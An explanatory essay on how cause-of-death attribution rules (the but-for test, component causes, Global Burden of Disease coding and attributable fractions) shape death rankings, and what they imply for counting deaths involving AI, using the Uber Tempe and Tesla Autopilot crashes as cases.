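# Counting deaths by cause, and how attribution choices set the rank of AI among threats

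## How one death can have many causes

Cause-of-death attribution is the practice of deciding which cause or causes to attribute a death to. A cause can be a disease, an injury, a habit such as smoking, a machine, a company or a government. Doctors, epidemiologists, historians and courts all make these decisions, and more recently so do people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They don't all use the same attribution rule, or method of choosing which causes to count. Because almost every death has more than one cause, the choice of rule strongly affects how threats rank.

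On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The woman died at the scene of multiple blunt force injuries. The car hit her at 39 mph, under the 45 mph limit. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs directed pedestrians to it, but bricks on the median formed what looked like a path. Her blood contained drugs that can impair judgment. The car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's design left emergency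 braking to the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

Each of these facts is a candidate for the cause of the death, but some are closer to it than others. The proximate cause is the one nearest to the death in the chain of events, here the blunt force injuries. Official statistics use the underlying cause. *Cause of death*, the World Health Organization's guide to those statistics, defines this as the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. For Tempe, that is roughly a pedestrian hit by a car. INED's *Certification of causes of death in Europe*, a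 guide for certifying doctors, lists recording only the injury as a common error.

Risk factors are further back in the causal chain. They are conditions or exposures that make a death more likely, and here they include the drugs, the dark, the operator's distraction and the speed (39 mph is legal there and still enough to kill). The causes also include technologies, such as the car, the phone and the driving software, and institutions, such as Uber, the state of Arizona and the city that laid the bricks. All of these descriptions can be true at once. The woman died of her injuries, she was injured because the car hit her, the car hit her because neither the software nor the operator braked for her, and the operator was alone with her phone because Uber had arranged things that way.

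### The but-for test

The usual test of causation is the but-for test, under which X caused a death if the death would not have happened without X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The test needs a small adjustment for deaths, because everyone eventually dies, with or without X. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) includes that adjustment by defining a cause as something without which the event would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later.

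The operator's distraction probably passes the test, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The driving software is harder to judge because we have to imagine what would replace it. If an ordinary driver watching the road replaces it, the woman probably lives. If the same operator is watching the same television show in a Volvo with its own emergency braking switched on, the answer depends on how well that braking works at night. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty with a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver, where we have to decide whether the heavy seas would have wrecked it anyway. Every claim that an AI system caused a death relies on an imagined alternative like these, called a baseline, which is usually unstated.

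Even with the baseline fixed, the but-for test fails in two well-known ways. One is overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose two fires reach a house together, each big enough to burn it down. Each would have burned the house without the other, so by the but-for test neither caused the damage. Similarly, if a patient had two infections, both lethal within the hour, a tally that applied the test strictly would assign that death no cause. Courts reject this result. A popular fix among legal theorists is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." Under this test, a fire counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to burn the house, even if another such set was also present. Both fires then count, but if one destroys the house before the other arrives, only the first does.

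The but-for test also counts far too many things as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, the defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required oxygen over England, timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII. If absences count too, the causes include the lack of Martian spaceships to help the Armada. Likewise, the Tempe death would not have happened if Tempe had never been founded. Nobody would put the city's founding on a death certificate, but the but-for test gives no reason to leave it off. Reasons to exclude a cause have to come from what a doctor can observe, what a health ministry can change or whom a court can punish. Attribution rules differ on which of these matters, so two careful people can agree on every fact about a death and still attribute it to different causes.

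### Rothman's model of component causes

Few diseases have a single cause, so epidemiologists met this problem early. *Educational note*, a short history of the idea, contrasts the single-cause definitions of the 1950s and after with the model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. In that model, a sufficient cause is a complete causal mechanism, a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. Each member of the set is called a component cause, and the set is minimal because the mechanism does not operate if any component is missing. People often draw the set as a pie with the components as slices, but a bigger slice does not mean a larger contribution.

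Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with a broken hip. A head injury permanently disturbs someone's balance, and many years later they fall on an icy path and break a hip. The old injury, the ice, the shoes, the wind and the missing handrail can all be components of one sufficient cause. Asking what percentage of the fracture belongs to the ice makes little sense, because either a handrail or better balance might have prevented it entirely.

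The same applies to populations. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are all causal, people who do both would have had a rate of 3 had they never smoked, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75 per cent. Had they never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 per cent, and the two shares add up to 142 per cent.

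The cases attributed to smoking and alcohol add up to 17, though there were only 12, because some are counted twice. Of the 12 cases, 1 would have occurred without either habit. Drinking caused 2 with no contribution from smoking, and smoking caused 3 with no contribution from drinking. The other 6 needed both habits (assuming no case had two complete mechanisms at work at once), so they belong to both smoking's 9 and alcohol's 8. With more components the total keeps rising, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that it "has no upper limit". *The causal pie model*, which applies the idea to biology, gives the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source, so its light has "500% causality".

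Their paper also recounts a real argument that went wrong on this point. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left far less than 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure may well have been too high, but this reasoning didn't show that, because a cancer that needed both asbestos and cigarettes belongs in both shares. Likewise, even if known causes already explain all of a set of deaths, AI could also explain some of them.

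A component cause does more harm where the other causes it needs are more common. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl whose shanks turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds every bird yellow corn sees yellow shanks in only one strain and calls the trait genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and varies the feed, calls it dietary. Both are right about their own flocks. Similarly, driving software that needs a watchful human will be involved in many deaths where operators are bored and few where they are alert, even if the software is the same.

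### Exclusive and overlapping counts

An exclusive count assigns each death to exactly one cause, so the totals for each cause add up to all deaths. National death statistics work this way. *Causes of death*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, explains that coders follow WHO rules to identify one disease or event for each person who has died. An overlapping count may assign one death to several causes, so the totals can add up to more than all deaths. Estimates of deaths from smoking or high blood pressure are overlapping counts. They use the population attributable fraction, which is the share of deaths that would not occur if exposure to a risk factor fell to its safest level.

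Exclusive counts allow a clear ranking and keep the total from exceeding the number of deaths, but they discard all but one cause of each death. Overlapping counts keep the other causes and show roughly what a government would gain by acting on each, but their rows cannot be added up or subtracted from 100, though people do this anyway. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* notes that reports attributing about 25 per cent of breast cancer to the major risk factors have been used to imply that the other 75 per cent has no known cause. Subtracting in this way is misleading because a case within the 25 per cent may have unknown causes too.

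### Causing a death and being to blame for it

When a court divides blame for a death, the shares add up to 100 per cent. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old bystander, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but in July the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that three state attorneys general were asking the appeals court to overturn it.

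Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that McGee's distraction was a but-for cause of the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was also a cause, because it worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. If they were right, the distraction and the design were both but-for causes, and the 67 to 33 split measures fault. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. If that is true, assigning Tesla any share of the blame was a mistake.

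Blame also depends on things that have no bearing on causation, including who died. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, and in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected no damages. A tally of deaths based on damages awards would miss those cases even where the software contributed just as much to the crash. Lawyers also deliberately limit which causes count by requiring a "proximate cause", which means a cause close enough to the death to justify liability, not necessarily the last one before it. A later person who acts freely and with great culpability usually relieves an earlier actor of liability, so a murderer who got crucial help from a chatbot would tend to be held solely responsible, even though the but-for test could still count the chatbot as a cause.

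The Tempe case shows how hard it is to separate cause from blame. The NTSB disclaims any assignment of fault or blame, yet it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight only as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ordering inexplicable, since the car had completed the same route 72 times and a loss of vigilance was inevitable. All four factors could be components of the same sufficient cause, and Rothman's model does not rank them. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, reported that an Arizona prosecutor decided Uber was not criminally liable. That decision does not change Uber's place in the causal chain.

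### A hundred deaths, counted several ways

In a hypothetical town, 100 people die in a year, and we know exactly what made the difference in each death. The town's hospital closed the year before, and its newer cars have driver-assistance software.

| Deaths | Underlying cause | Would not have happened without | Driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Heart disease | Smoking; hospital closure | Absent |
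| 10 | Heart disease | Hospital closure | Absent |
| 25 | Lung cancer | Smoking | Absent |
| 20 | Road crash | Alcohol; hospital closure | Running, made no difference |
| 15 | Road crash | Inattention; hospital closure; driving software | Running, made the difference |

By underlying cause, heart disease comes first with 40 deaths, ahead of road crashes with 35 and lung cancer with 25. By personal habit, smoking comes first with 55. If institutions are eligible too, the hospital closure beats everything with 75. The factors in the third column add up to 180 deaths in a town that had 100. (The cars and the roads pass the but-for test as well. The table leaves them out, as real tables do.)

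The software's total also depends on how the same deaths are counted. It is zero in a count by underlying cause, because the software is not listed as one. If juries split the blame for the last 15 crashes as they did in Florida, its maker is responsible for the equivalent of about 5 deaths. Fifteen deaths are AI-attributable, meaning they would not have happened without the AI system. If a newspaper reports that the software played some part in every crash where it was running, there are 35 AI-linked deaths, a looser class that includes cases where the system made no difference.

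The claims that AI has killed very few people and that it is among the gravest threats may rest on different counting rules as well as different expectations of the future. Suppose someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and a million people die. A ranking of diseases would list the deaths under infection. A court would look for the person who released the pathogen. If that person worked for a government, a historian might call the deaths democide, R. J. Rummel's term for the killing of people by governments outside combat. A forecaster asked about AI catastrophe might attribute all million deaths to AI. Each could be applying a rule correctly. But comparing the forecaster's figure with the official toll of malaria or cancer is misleading, because the AI figure includes every death in which AI was one cause among several, while the official tolls include only deaths for which coders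 chose that disease over all other causes.

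## Assigning each death to a single disease or injury

The best-known exclusive count of the world's deaths comes from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a recurring study of deaths and health loss led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), published by the GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators in *The Lancet*, gives its latest results on causes of death. It covers every year from 1990 to 2023 and draws on 55,761 data sources, including death registers, surveys, cancer registries and police records. Only part of the final table comes straight from death certificates. The rest depends on coding rules, corrections and statistical models, any of which can move a death from one cause to another.

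### The certificate and the code

Suppose a man with diabetes and narrowed coronary arteries has a heart attack. His damaged heart begins to fail, fluid fills his lungs, and he dies in hospital. His doctor fills in a death certificate that follows a WHO template. In Part I, the doctor writes the chain of events backwards, starting with the fluid in the lungs that killed him directly, then heart failure, then the heart attack, then coronary artery disease. In Part II, the doctor lists conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of that chain, such as his diabetes.

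A coder, or often a computer program, then translates the certificate into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the WHO's list of codes for diseases, injuries and their external causes. The coder starts with the condition on the lowest completed line of Part I. If that condition could have led to everything above it, it is normally the underlying cause. Otherwise, the coder looks for another sequence that ends in the condition on the top line. Further rules adjust the choice, for instance when the selected condition is vague and the certificate lists a more specific one. The coder assigns the man's death to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. His diabetes is not counted, although he might have lived longer without it.

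Coders can check that the doctor's sequence is medically possible, but they usually can't confirm that it happened. If a doctor had thought that diabetes damaged the man's arteries and had written it at the bottom of Part I, coders could have assigned the same death to diabetes.

### Deaths that no doctor certifies

If the man dies at home in a place with few doctors, there may be no death certificate. Researchers in many such places use verbal autopsy. An interviewer visits the family, usually weeks or months later, and asks a standard set of questions about symptoms, how long they lasted, earlier illnesses and any injury. A doctor or a computer program then works out the most likely cause from the answers. This is harder if the widow remembers a week of fever than if she remembers sudden crushing chest pain, because malaria, typhoid, pneumonia and several other infections could explain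 the fever.

Registers and verbal autopsy studies also miss deaths. The GBD researchers discard a source if it captures less than half of the deaths in a given place and year, and they scale up the others. Say a register holds 600 of an estimated 1,000 deaths among women in one age group, and 150 of the 600 were from heart disease. The researchers apply the same share, a quarter, to all 1,000 deaths and get 250. This assumes that the 400 unregistered women died of the same mix of causes as the 600, which is doubtful if their deaths went unregistered because they lived far from a hospital.

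### Garbage codes

A hospital doctor in a hurry might write only "heart failure". That is true, but something else must have made the heart fail, so heart failure can't be the underlying cause. GBD researchers use the term "garbage codes" for causes like this that are too vague, implausible, or only a step on the way to death. *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States*, an account of GBD results for that country, gives senility and unspecified cancer as further examples. In GBD 2023, researchers reassigned 12.6 per cent of US deaths because of garbage codes, ranging from 8.4 per cent in South Dakota to 21.3 per cent in Alabama. Differences in recorded heart disease between those two states may therefore partly reflect how their doctors fill in forms.

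The method of reassignment depends on the code. *Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023*, which applies the GBD procedure to Swedish records, describes the method for left ventricular failure, a form of heart failure. Researchers look for certificates on which doctors correctly listed it as a step in a longer chain of causes. The underlying causes on those certificates show where the badly certified deaths could belong, and a regression sets the proportion assigned to each. For unspecified cancer, researchers rely on the fact that specific cancers look rare wherever the vague label is common. The simplest method divides the vaguely coded deaths among specific causes in proportion to the deaths already properly coded to each.

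The researchers make these adjustments for populations, by age, sex, place and year, without reviewing individual deaths. The total for heart disease therefore includes deaths that no one has individually attributed to it. The researchers discard a source's data for any place and year in which major garbage codes make up more than half of the deaths. They excluded 283 country-years of data under this rule and the one about missing deaths.

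For the pandemic years, the researchers also reassigned some deaths that had been recorded with a specific cause. An algorithm searched the death registers for causes that rose above their earlier trend in 2020 to 2022. If the excess rose and fell with the COVID-19 death rate, the researchers treated part of it as misdiagnosed COVID-19. To calculate that part, they estimated how many deaths the cause would have had without a pandemic, subtracted that from the recorded number, and scaled the difference by how closely it tracked COVID-19. They then moved those deaths to COVID-19, so an exclusive count can also depend on a baseline.

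### Filling the gaps with CODEm

At this point the researchers have reasonably clean data for some places and years and none for others, but the GBD has an estimate for every age group in 204 countries and territories in every year. For 214 of the 292 causes, the estimates come from the Cause of Death Ensemble model (CODEm), which builds many candidate models of a cause's death rate. The candidates differ in their statistical form and in their predictors, which for lung cancer might include smoking rates and air pollution.

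The researchers choose among the candidate models by out-of-sample prediction. They fit each model to part of the data and measure how far its predictions are from the rest. This guards against choosing a model that matches the known figures only because it was fitted to their quirks. CODEm combines the candidates, weighting each by how well it predicted. The other 78 causes have their own methods because the data are very scarce, reporting changed during the period, or the disease behaves unusually.

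When each disease is modeled separately, the estimated deaths do not add up to the right total. Suppose the models produce 1,100 deaths in a group where demographers estimate 1,000. Researchers scale the causes to fit, so a disease with 110 deaths might end up with 100, even though there is no new evidence about it. In the published figures for 2023, the three broadest groups of causes add up to 60,043,100 deaths, exactly the estimate for all causes.

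Finally, the researchers produce 250 versions of every estimate and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of them, which they call the uncertainty interval.

### The leading causes in 2023

About 60.0 million people died in 2023 (interval 59.0 to 61.2 million). The table lists the eleven causes with the most deaths in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, at the level of detail that GBD rankings normally use. The last column adjusts for the age of the population.

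| Cause | Deaths, millions (95% interval) | Years of life lost, millions | Age-standardised deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.91 (8.04–9.66) | 182.6 | 99.8 |
| Stroke | 6.79 (6.06–7.47) | 139.9 | 75.9 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.43 (2.96–4.08) | 59.9 | 38.4 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.50 (2.24–2.81) | 98.4 | 31.6 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.21 (0.55–5.36) | 27.6 | 25.9 |
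| Lung cancer | 2.04 (1.86–2.21) | 46.1 | 22.2 |
| Diabetes | 2.00 (1.69–2.31) | 46.0 | 22.1 |
| Neonatal disorders | 1.63 (1.51–1.75) | 146.4 | 26.7 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.52 (1.33–1.70) | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 1.49 (1.18–1.83) | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| Road injuries | 1.34 (1.04–1.58) | 66.7 | 16.1 |

Heart disease and stroke are clearly ahead of the other causes. The order below them is less certain. Dementia is fifth, but it would rank third at the top of its uncertainty interval and fall out of the table at the bottom. Lung cancer and diabetes are so close that their order means almost nothing. Even if every estimate were exact, the ranking would still depend on how we group the causes and what we count.

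### How finely to divide the causes

The GBD arranges causes in four levels. Level 1 has three groups: non-communicable diseases, with 44.8 million deaths in 2023; communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases, with 10.3 million; and injuries, with 4.9 million. Level 2 has 22 clusters, such as cardiovascular diseases. Level 3 has the causes in the table, and Level 4 divides some of them further.

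Lung cancer is the highest-ranked cancer at Level 3, in sixth place. But all cancers together killed 10.4 million people, more than ischaemic heart disease did. A ranking that groups all cancers but lists heart disease and stroke separately can accurately put cancer first. Grouping the diseases of the heart and blood vessels as well puts them first again, with 19.2 million deaths.

Stroke shows the same effect in the other direction. Level 4 splits it into ischaemic stroke (3.28 million deaths), bleeding within the brain (3.16 million) and bleeding around it (0.36 million). Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which Level 4 does not split, then moves up to second place with 3.43 million deaths. The list ranks it above ischaemic stroke even though the difference between them is well within the uncertainty.

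The right level of detail depends on what the reader needs to decide. A cardiologist may want the types of stroke counted separately because they need different treatment, while a finance minister may only want to know how much to spend on cardiovascular disease as a whole. Mixing broad and narrow items in a single list makes them hard to compare. Lists of global threats often have this problem, since "war" or "AI" is more like a Level 2 cluster than a particular disease.

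### Deaths or years of life lost

A count of deaths gives the same weight to the death of a newborn as to that of a 90-year-old. Years of life lost is a measure that gives more weight to early deaths. To calculate it, the GBD researchers multiply the number of deaths at each age by a standard remaining life expectancy for that age, based on the lowest death rates found in any country. Someone who dies in a country with low life expectancy is therefore counted as losing as many years as someone who dies at the same age in Japan.

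On this measure, neonatal disorders, which include premature birth and lack of oxygen during birth, rise from eighth place to second. Each neonatal death counts as about 90 years of life lost, compared with about 20 for a death from ischaemic heart disease and 12 for one from dementia. Road injuries, which kill many young adults, rise from eleventh place to fifth. Dementia falls well down the list.

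Heart disease still causes the most years of life lost in total, at 182.6 million compared with 146.4 million for neonatal disorders. Neonatal disorders have the higher age-standardised rate, at 2,399 years lost per 100,000 people compared with 2,020 for heart disease. The collaborators call neonatal disorders the leading cause of years of life lost, which is true of the rate but not of the total.

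Counting years of life lost instead of deaths is a moral choice as much as a statistical one. It fits the common view that dying at 5 is worse than dying at 85, and it shows where prevention would add the most years of life. It also implies that saving one baby matters more than saving four people with heart disease, which many people would hesitate to accept.

### Crude or age-standardised rates

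A crude death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population. An age-standardised rate is the death rate a population would have if its age structure matched a fixed standard. Without this adjustment, Japan would look less healthy than Niger for some diseases just because its population is older.

The choice of standard population affects the ranking. With about 8.1 billion people alive in 2023, the crude death rates were roughly 110 per 100,000 for ischaemic heart disease and 20 for neonatal disorders. The age-standardised rates were 99.8 and 26.7, evidently because the standard population has a larger share of newborns and a smaller share of old people than the real one. Standardisation moves neonatal disorders from eighth to fifth among causes of death, and from second to first among causes of lost years of life.

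Standardising for age can also reverse a trend. Deaths from ischaemic heart disease rose by 41.5 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while the age-standardised rate fell by 28.9 per cent. The population grew and aged, but people of any given age became less likely to die of the disease. Hospital planners need the number of deaths, while anyone asking whether treatment and prevention have worked needs the age-standardised rate.

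The GBD ranks causes of death by age-standardised rate, and COVID-19 made the largest recent move in that ranking. In 2021 it came first, with 9.42 million deaths and a rate of 110.5 per 100,000 (105.9 to 113.9), just ahead of ischaemic heart disease at 102.9 (94.4 to 109.5). By 2023 it had fallen to twentieth, with about 798,000 deaths and a rate of 9.3, and heart disease and stroke were back in first and second place. A single year's ranking is a poor guide to rare events that kill millions, since COVID-19 would have been absent from a ranking of threats in 2019 and looks minor in one from 2023.

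### When there is little to model

The obvious objection to CODEm is that it produces estimates where there are no data. The GBD researchers had death-register data for only 83 country-years from 2020, 67 from 2021 and 38 from 2022, and they say they estimate causes even for groups with no reported deaths. Out-of-sample testing can't fully answer this objection, because researchers can test predictions only where causes of death have been recorded. If countries without records differ from those with records in some way that the predictors miss, their estimates could be poor even though the model tests well.

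The case for estimating anyway is that a donor with money to allocate will otherwise guess, or treat the missing deaths as zero, and the countries without registers are often those with the most preventable deaths. The researchers also rate the registers and verbal autopsy data from one to five stars, and their uncertainty intervals widen where the evidence is poor. Both help, as long as people quote the intervals along with the estimates. For malaria, for example, the 2023 estimate is 670,000 deaths, with an interval from 261,000 to 1.26 million.

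One of the best-known disagreements between the GBD's producers and the WHO was over malaria deaths. In 2012 the institute in Seattle estimated that malaria had killed 1.24 million people in 2010, while the WHO's estimate was 655,000. Much of the gap was in deaths of people over the age of five. The WHO held that people who survive repeated infections in childhood become largely immune, so few adults in the worst-affected parts of Africa die of malaria. The institute's model used verbal autopsies that attributed many adult deaths to the disease. Critics objected that families can't tell malaria from other fevers. Christopher Murray, who led the study, said that hospital records and other sources also showed adults dying of malaria.

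The two sides were counting largely the same deaths but disagreed about which fever had caused them. Their figures have since come much closer. The WHO estimated 597,000 malaria deaths in 2023, well within the GBD's uncertainty interval. That agreement is reassuring, but both estimates still rely on models in the countries where most of the deaths occur.

### Killings by states, and deaths involving AI

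For injuries, coders record what happened as well as what it did to the body. ICD-10, the edition behind most current statistics, has one set of codes for operations of war (Y36) and another for legal intervention (Y35), which covers police killings and executions. The GBD has two similar categories, and attributes 159,100 deaths in 2023 to "conflict and terrorism" (125,600 to 208,600) and 8,900 to "police conflict and executions" (6,300 to 13,300). At Level 2 it puts both in the same cluster as suicide and murder.

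Neither category measures how many people governments kill. The conflict category includes soldiers killed in combat and civilians killed by rebels, and it does not separate deaths by killer. Some killings by governments also fall outside both categories. If a police officer shoots someone and the death certificate mentions only a gunshot, the death can be counted as an ordinary homicide. A prisoner starved by guards may be counted under malnutrition, and one who dies of typhus caught in a camp may be counted under infection. Historians estimating how many people a government killed have to start from other records.

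Deaths involving AI are spread across the list in the same way. The GBD defines suicide as deliberate bodily harm to oneself, and *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* lists the ICD-10 codes that count: X60 to X64.9, X66 to X84.9 and Y87.0. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fall under one of these codes. The GBD then divides suicides only by whether the person used a firearm, so it has no category for suicides involving a chatbot, a lost job or a divorce.

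Coders classify a driverless-car death by how the victim was travelling and what hit them. The woman killed in Tempe would come under V03, for a pedestrian in a collision with a car, van or pick-up truck. The GBD would count her among its pedestrian road injuries, which killed about 401,000 people in 2023. A passenger killed in the same car would fall into a different road-injury category. If an AI-guided drone kills someone in a war, the death is counted under conflict. If hospital software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the death will most likely be counted under cancer.

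No ICD-10 code or GBD injury category identifies AI, so its absence from these rankings is not evidence that it kills few people. The rankings also obscure deaths from poor medical care. The GBD attributes about 102,500 deaths in 2023 to the adverse effects of medical treatment. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), commenting on the study in an online forum for health professionals, complains that it provides little information on the quality of care, and cites an estimate that poor care causes more than 20,000 deaths a day (over 7 million a year) in low- and middle-income countries. The GBD already counts those deaths under the diseases that better care would have prevented or treated.

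The lists of causes can gain new categories. The WHO gave COVID-19 an emergency code within months of its appearance, and GBD 2023 separated electrocution from a broader category for the first time, with 42,400 deaths. AI could get a category too, but in an exclusive count, every death assigned to it would have to be removed from another category, such as road injuries or suicide. Coders would need a rule for when to assign a death to the software rather than the crash. They could avoid that choice by keeping the underlying cause and adding a second code for AI involvement, but the AI deaths would then be in an overlapping count.

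## Attributing deaths to risk factors

A man who dies of a heart attack is counted under ischaemic heart disease in the single-cause list, whether or not he smoked. To count deaths from smoking, epidemiologists compare the real population with an imagined one in which nobody smoked. This method, called comparative risk assessment, can count the same death under more than one risk factor.

### From exposure to deaths

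*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), by the GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, describes the current version of the GBD's method. The researchers first estimate exposure, meaning how many people have a risk factor and how much of it. For most factors they use surveys and published studies, and for outdoor air pollution they add satellite data. They then pool trials and studies that follow people over time to estimate the relative risk, which is the death rate from a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people.

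Attributing deaths to a risk factor also requires a baseline level of exposure. The GBD uses the theoretical minimum-risk exposure level, which is the level that would do the least harm. For smoking this is zero, but for blood pressure it is above zero, because people need some blood pressure to live. The level only has to be possible in theory, so the number of deaths attributed to a risk factor is usually higher than the number any government could prevent in practice.

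Exposure, relative risk and the minimum-risk level together give the population attributable fraction (PAF). For a risk factor that people either have or don't have, the formula is:

PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. Suppose that 30 per cent of a town's 100,000 people smoke, and that in one year a disease kills 1 per cent of the non-smokers and 2 per cent of the smokers. It kills 700 non-smokers and 600 smokers, 1,300 people in all. If nobody had smoked, it would have killed 1,000. Smoking therefore accounts for 300 of the 1,300 deaths, and the formula gives the same share, 0.3 divided by 1.3, or about 0.23.

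The last step is to multiply the fraction by the number of deaths from the disease in the single-cause list. If the disease killed 50,000 people nationwide, about 11,500 of those deaths would be attributable to smoking. In practice, researchers use several levels of exposure, such as current, former and never smokers, and repeat the calculation for each age group and sex.

Nobody can say which 300 of the town's 600 dead smokers died from smoking, because the figure is a difference in deaths between two populations. It also depends on the relative risk being causal. If smokers drink more than non-smokers, drinking may cause some of their extra deaths, a problem called confounding. In that case, eliminating cigarettes would prevent fewer than 300 deaths.

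### Several risk factors at once

Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people and each of three risk factors has a PAF of 0.5. Counted separately, each factor accounts for 500 deaths, so the three add up to 150 per cent of the deaths that occurred. Removing the factors one after another leaves 500 deaths, then 250, then 125. Together they therefore account for 875 deaths, or 87.5 per cent, which is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This calculation works if people with one factor are no more likely to have the others, and if the relative risks multiply in people who have several.

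Although the three factors are identical, the one removed first gets credit for 500 deaths and the one removed last for only 125. Tables of risk factors show the deaths for each factor as if that factor were removed first, so no order has to be chosen.

Many risk factors also work through other risk factors, which epidemiologists call mediation. Eating a lot of salt raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure damages the heart. Suppose salt has a PAF of 0.2 for heart disease and high blood pressure has a PAF of 0.5. If they acted independently, together they would account for 60 per cent of the deaths. But if salt does all its damage by raising blood pressure, bringing everyone's blood pressure down to the minimum-risk level would also prevent the deaths from salt, so the joint figure is 50 per cent.

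The GBD researchers correct for this by estimating how much of one factor's effect passes through another, for 165 pairs of a risk factor and an outcome. These estimates can change. In earlier rounds, the researchers assumed that lead caused ischaemic heart disease only by raising blood pressure, but for 2023 they estimated lead's effect on the disease directly.

Mediation also raises the rank of factors late in the causal chain. The count for high blood pressure includes deaths that salt, excess weight or lead caused by raising blood pressure, so it tends to rank above each of them. That ranking is useful to a doctor who can prescribe blood pressure pills, but less useful to a regulator deciding how much salt to allow in bread.

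### The leading risk factors in 2023

The GBD 2023 analysis covers 88 risk factors and 676 pairings of a risk factor with a health outcome, such as smoking with lung cancer. It reports its main results in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) rather than deaths. A DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total is the years of life lost to early death plus the years people live with illness or injury, weighted by severity.

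The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. The 88 factors together accounted for 1.27 billion of them, or 45.5 per cent (43.4 to 47.8). These ten accounted for the most:

| Risk factor | Share of all DALYs, % (95% interval) | Range of possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| High systolic blood pressure | 8.4 (6.9–10.0) | 1–2 |
| Particulate air pollution, indoor and outdoor | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) | 1–2 |
| Smoking | 5.8 (4.8–7.1) | 3–6 |
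| High blood sugar | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) | 3–5 |
| Low birthweight and short gestation | 5.2 (4.7–5.7) | 3–6 |
| High body mass index | 4.9 (2.5–7.0) | 3–10 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 3.3 (2.8–3.8) | 6–10 |
| High LDL cholesterol | 3.2 (2.1–4.5) | 6–11 |
| Child growth failure | 3.0 (1.8–3.9) | 6–13 |
| Lead exposure | 2.6 (1.9–3.3) | 8–12 |

Even the three broadest groups of risk factors overlap substantially. Behavioural risks account for 808 million DALYs, metabolic risks for 507 million, and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million. These figures add up to 1.76 billion, almost half a billion more than the joint total, because about 409 million DALYs fall under two or all three groups.

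Ranking risk factors by deaths instead of DALYs would change the order. Iron deficiency ranks sixteenth by DALYs, just ahead of unsafe water, but it makes far more people ill than it kills. Low birthweight ranks high partly because each newborn's death counts as about 90 lost years. Air pollution kills many older people, so its share of deaths is larger than its share of DALYs. *The 2025 Lancet Countdown Latin America report* gives 8.1 million deaths from air pollution worldwide in 2021, which is more than a tenth of all deaths that year.

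The interval for smoking is not quite comparable with the others. The researchers normally widen their intervals when studies of a risk factor disagree, but they made an exception for tobacco because of concerns about how policymakers would interpret the wide intervals. The estimate for smoking therefore looks more precise than it would under the usual rule.

### The dispute over obesity deaths

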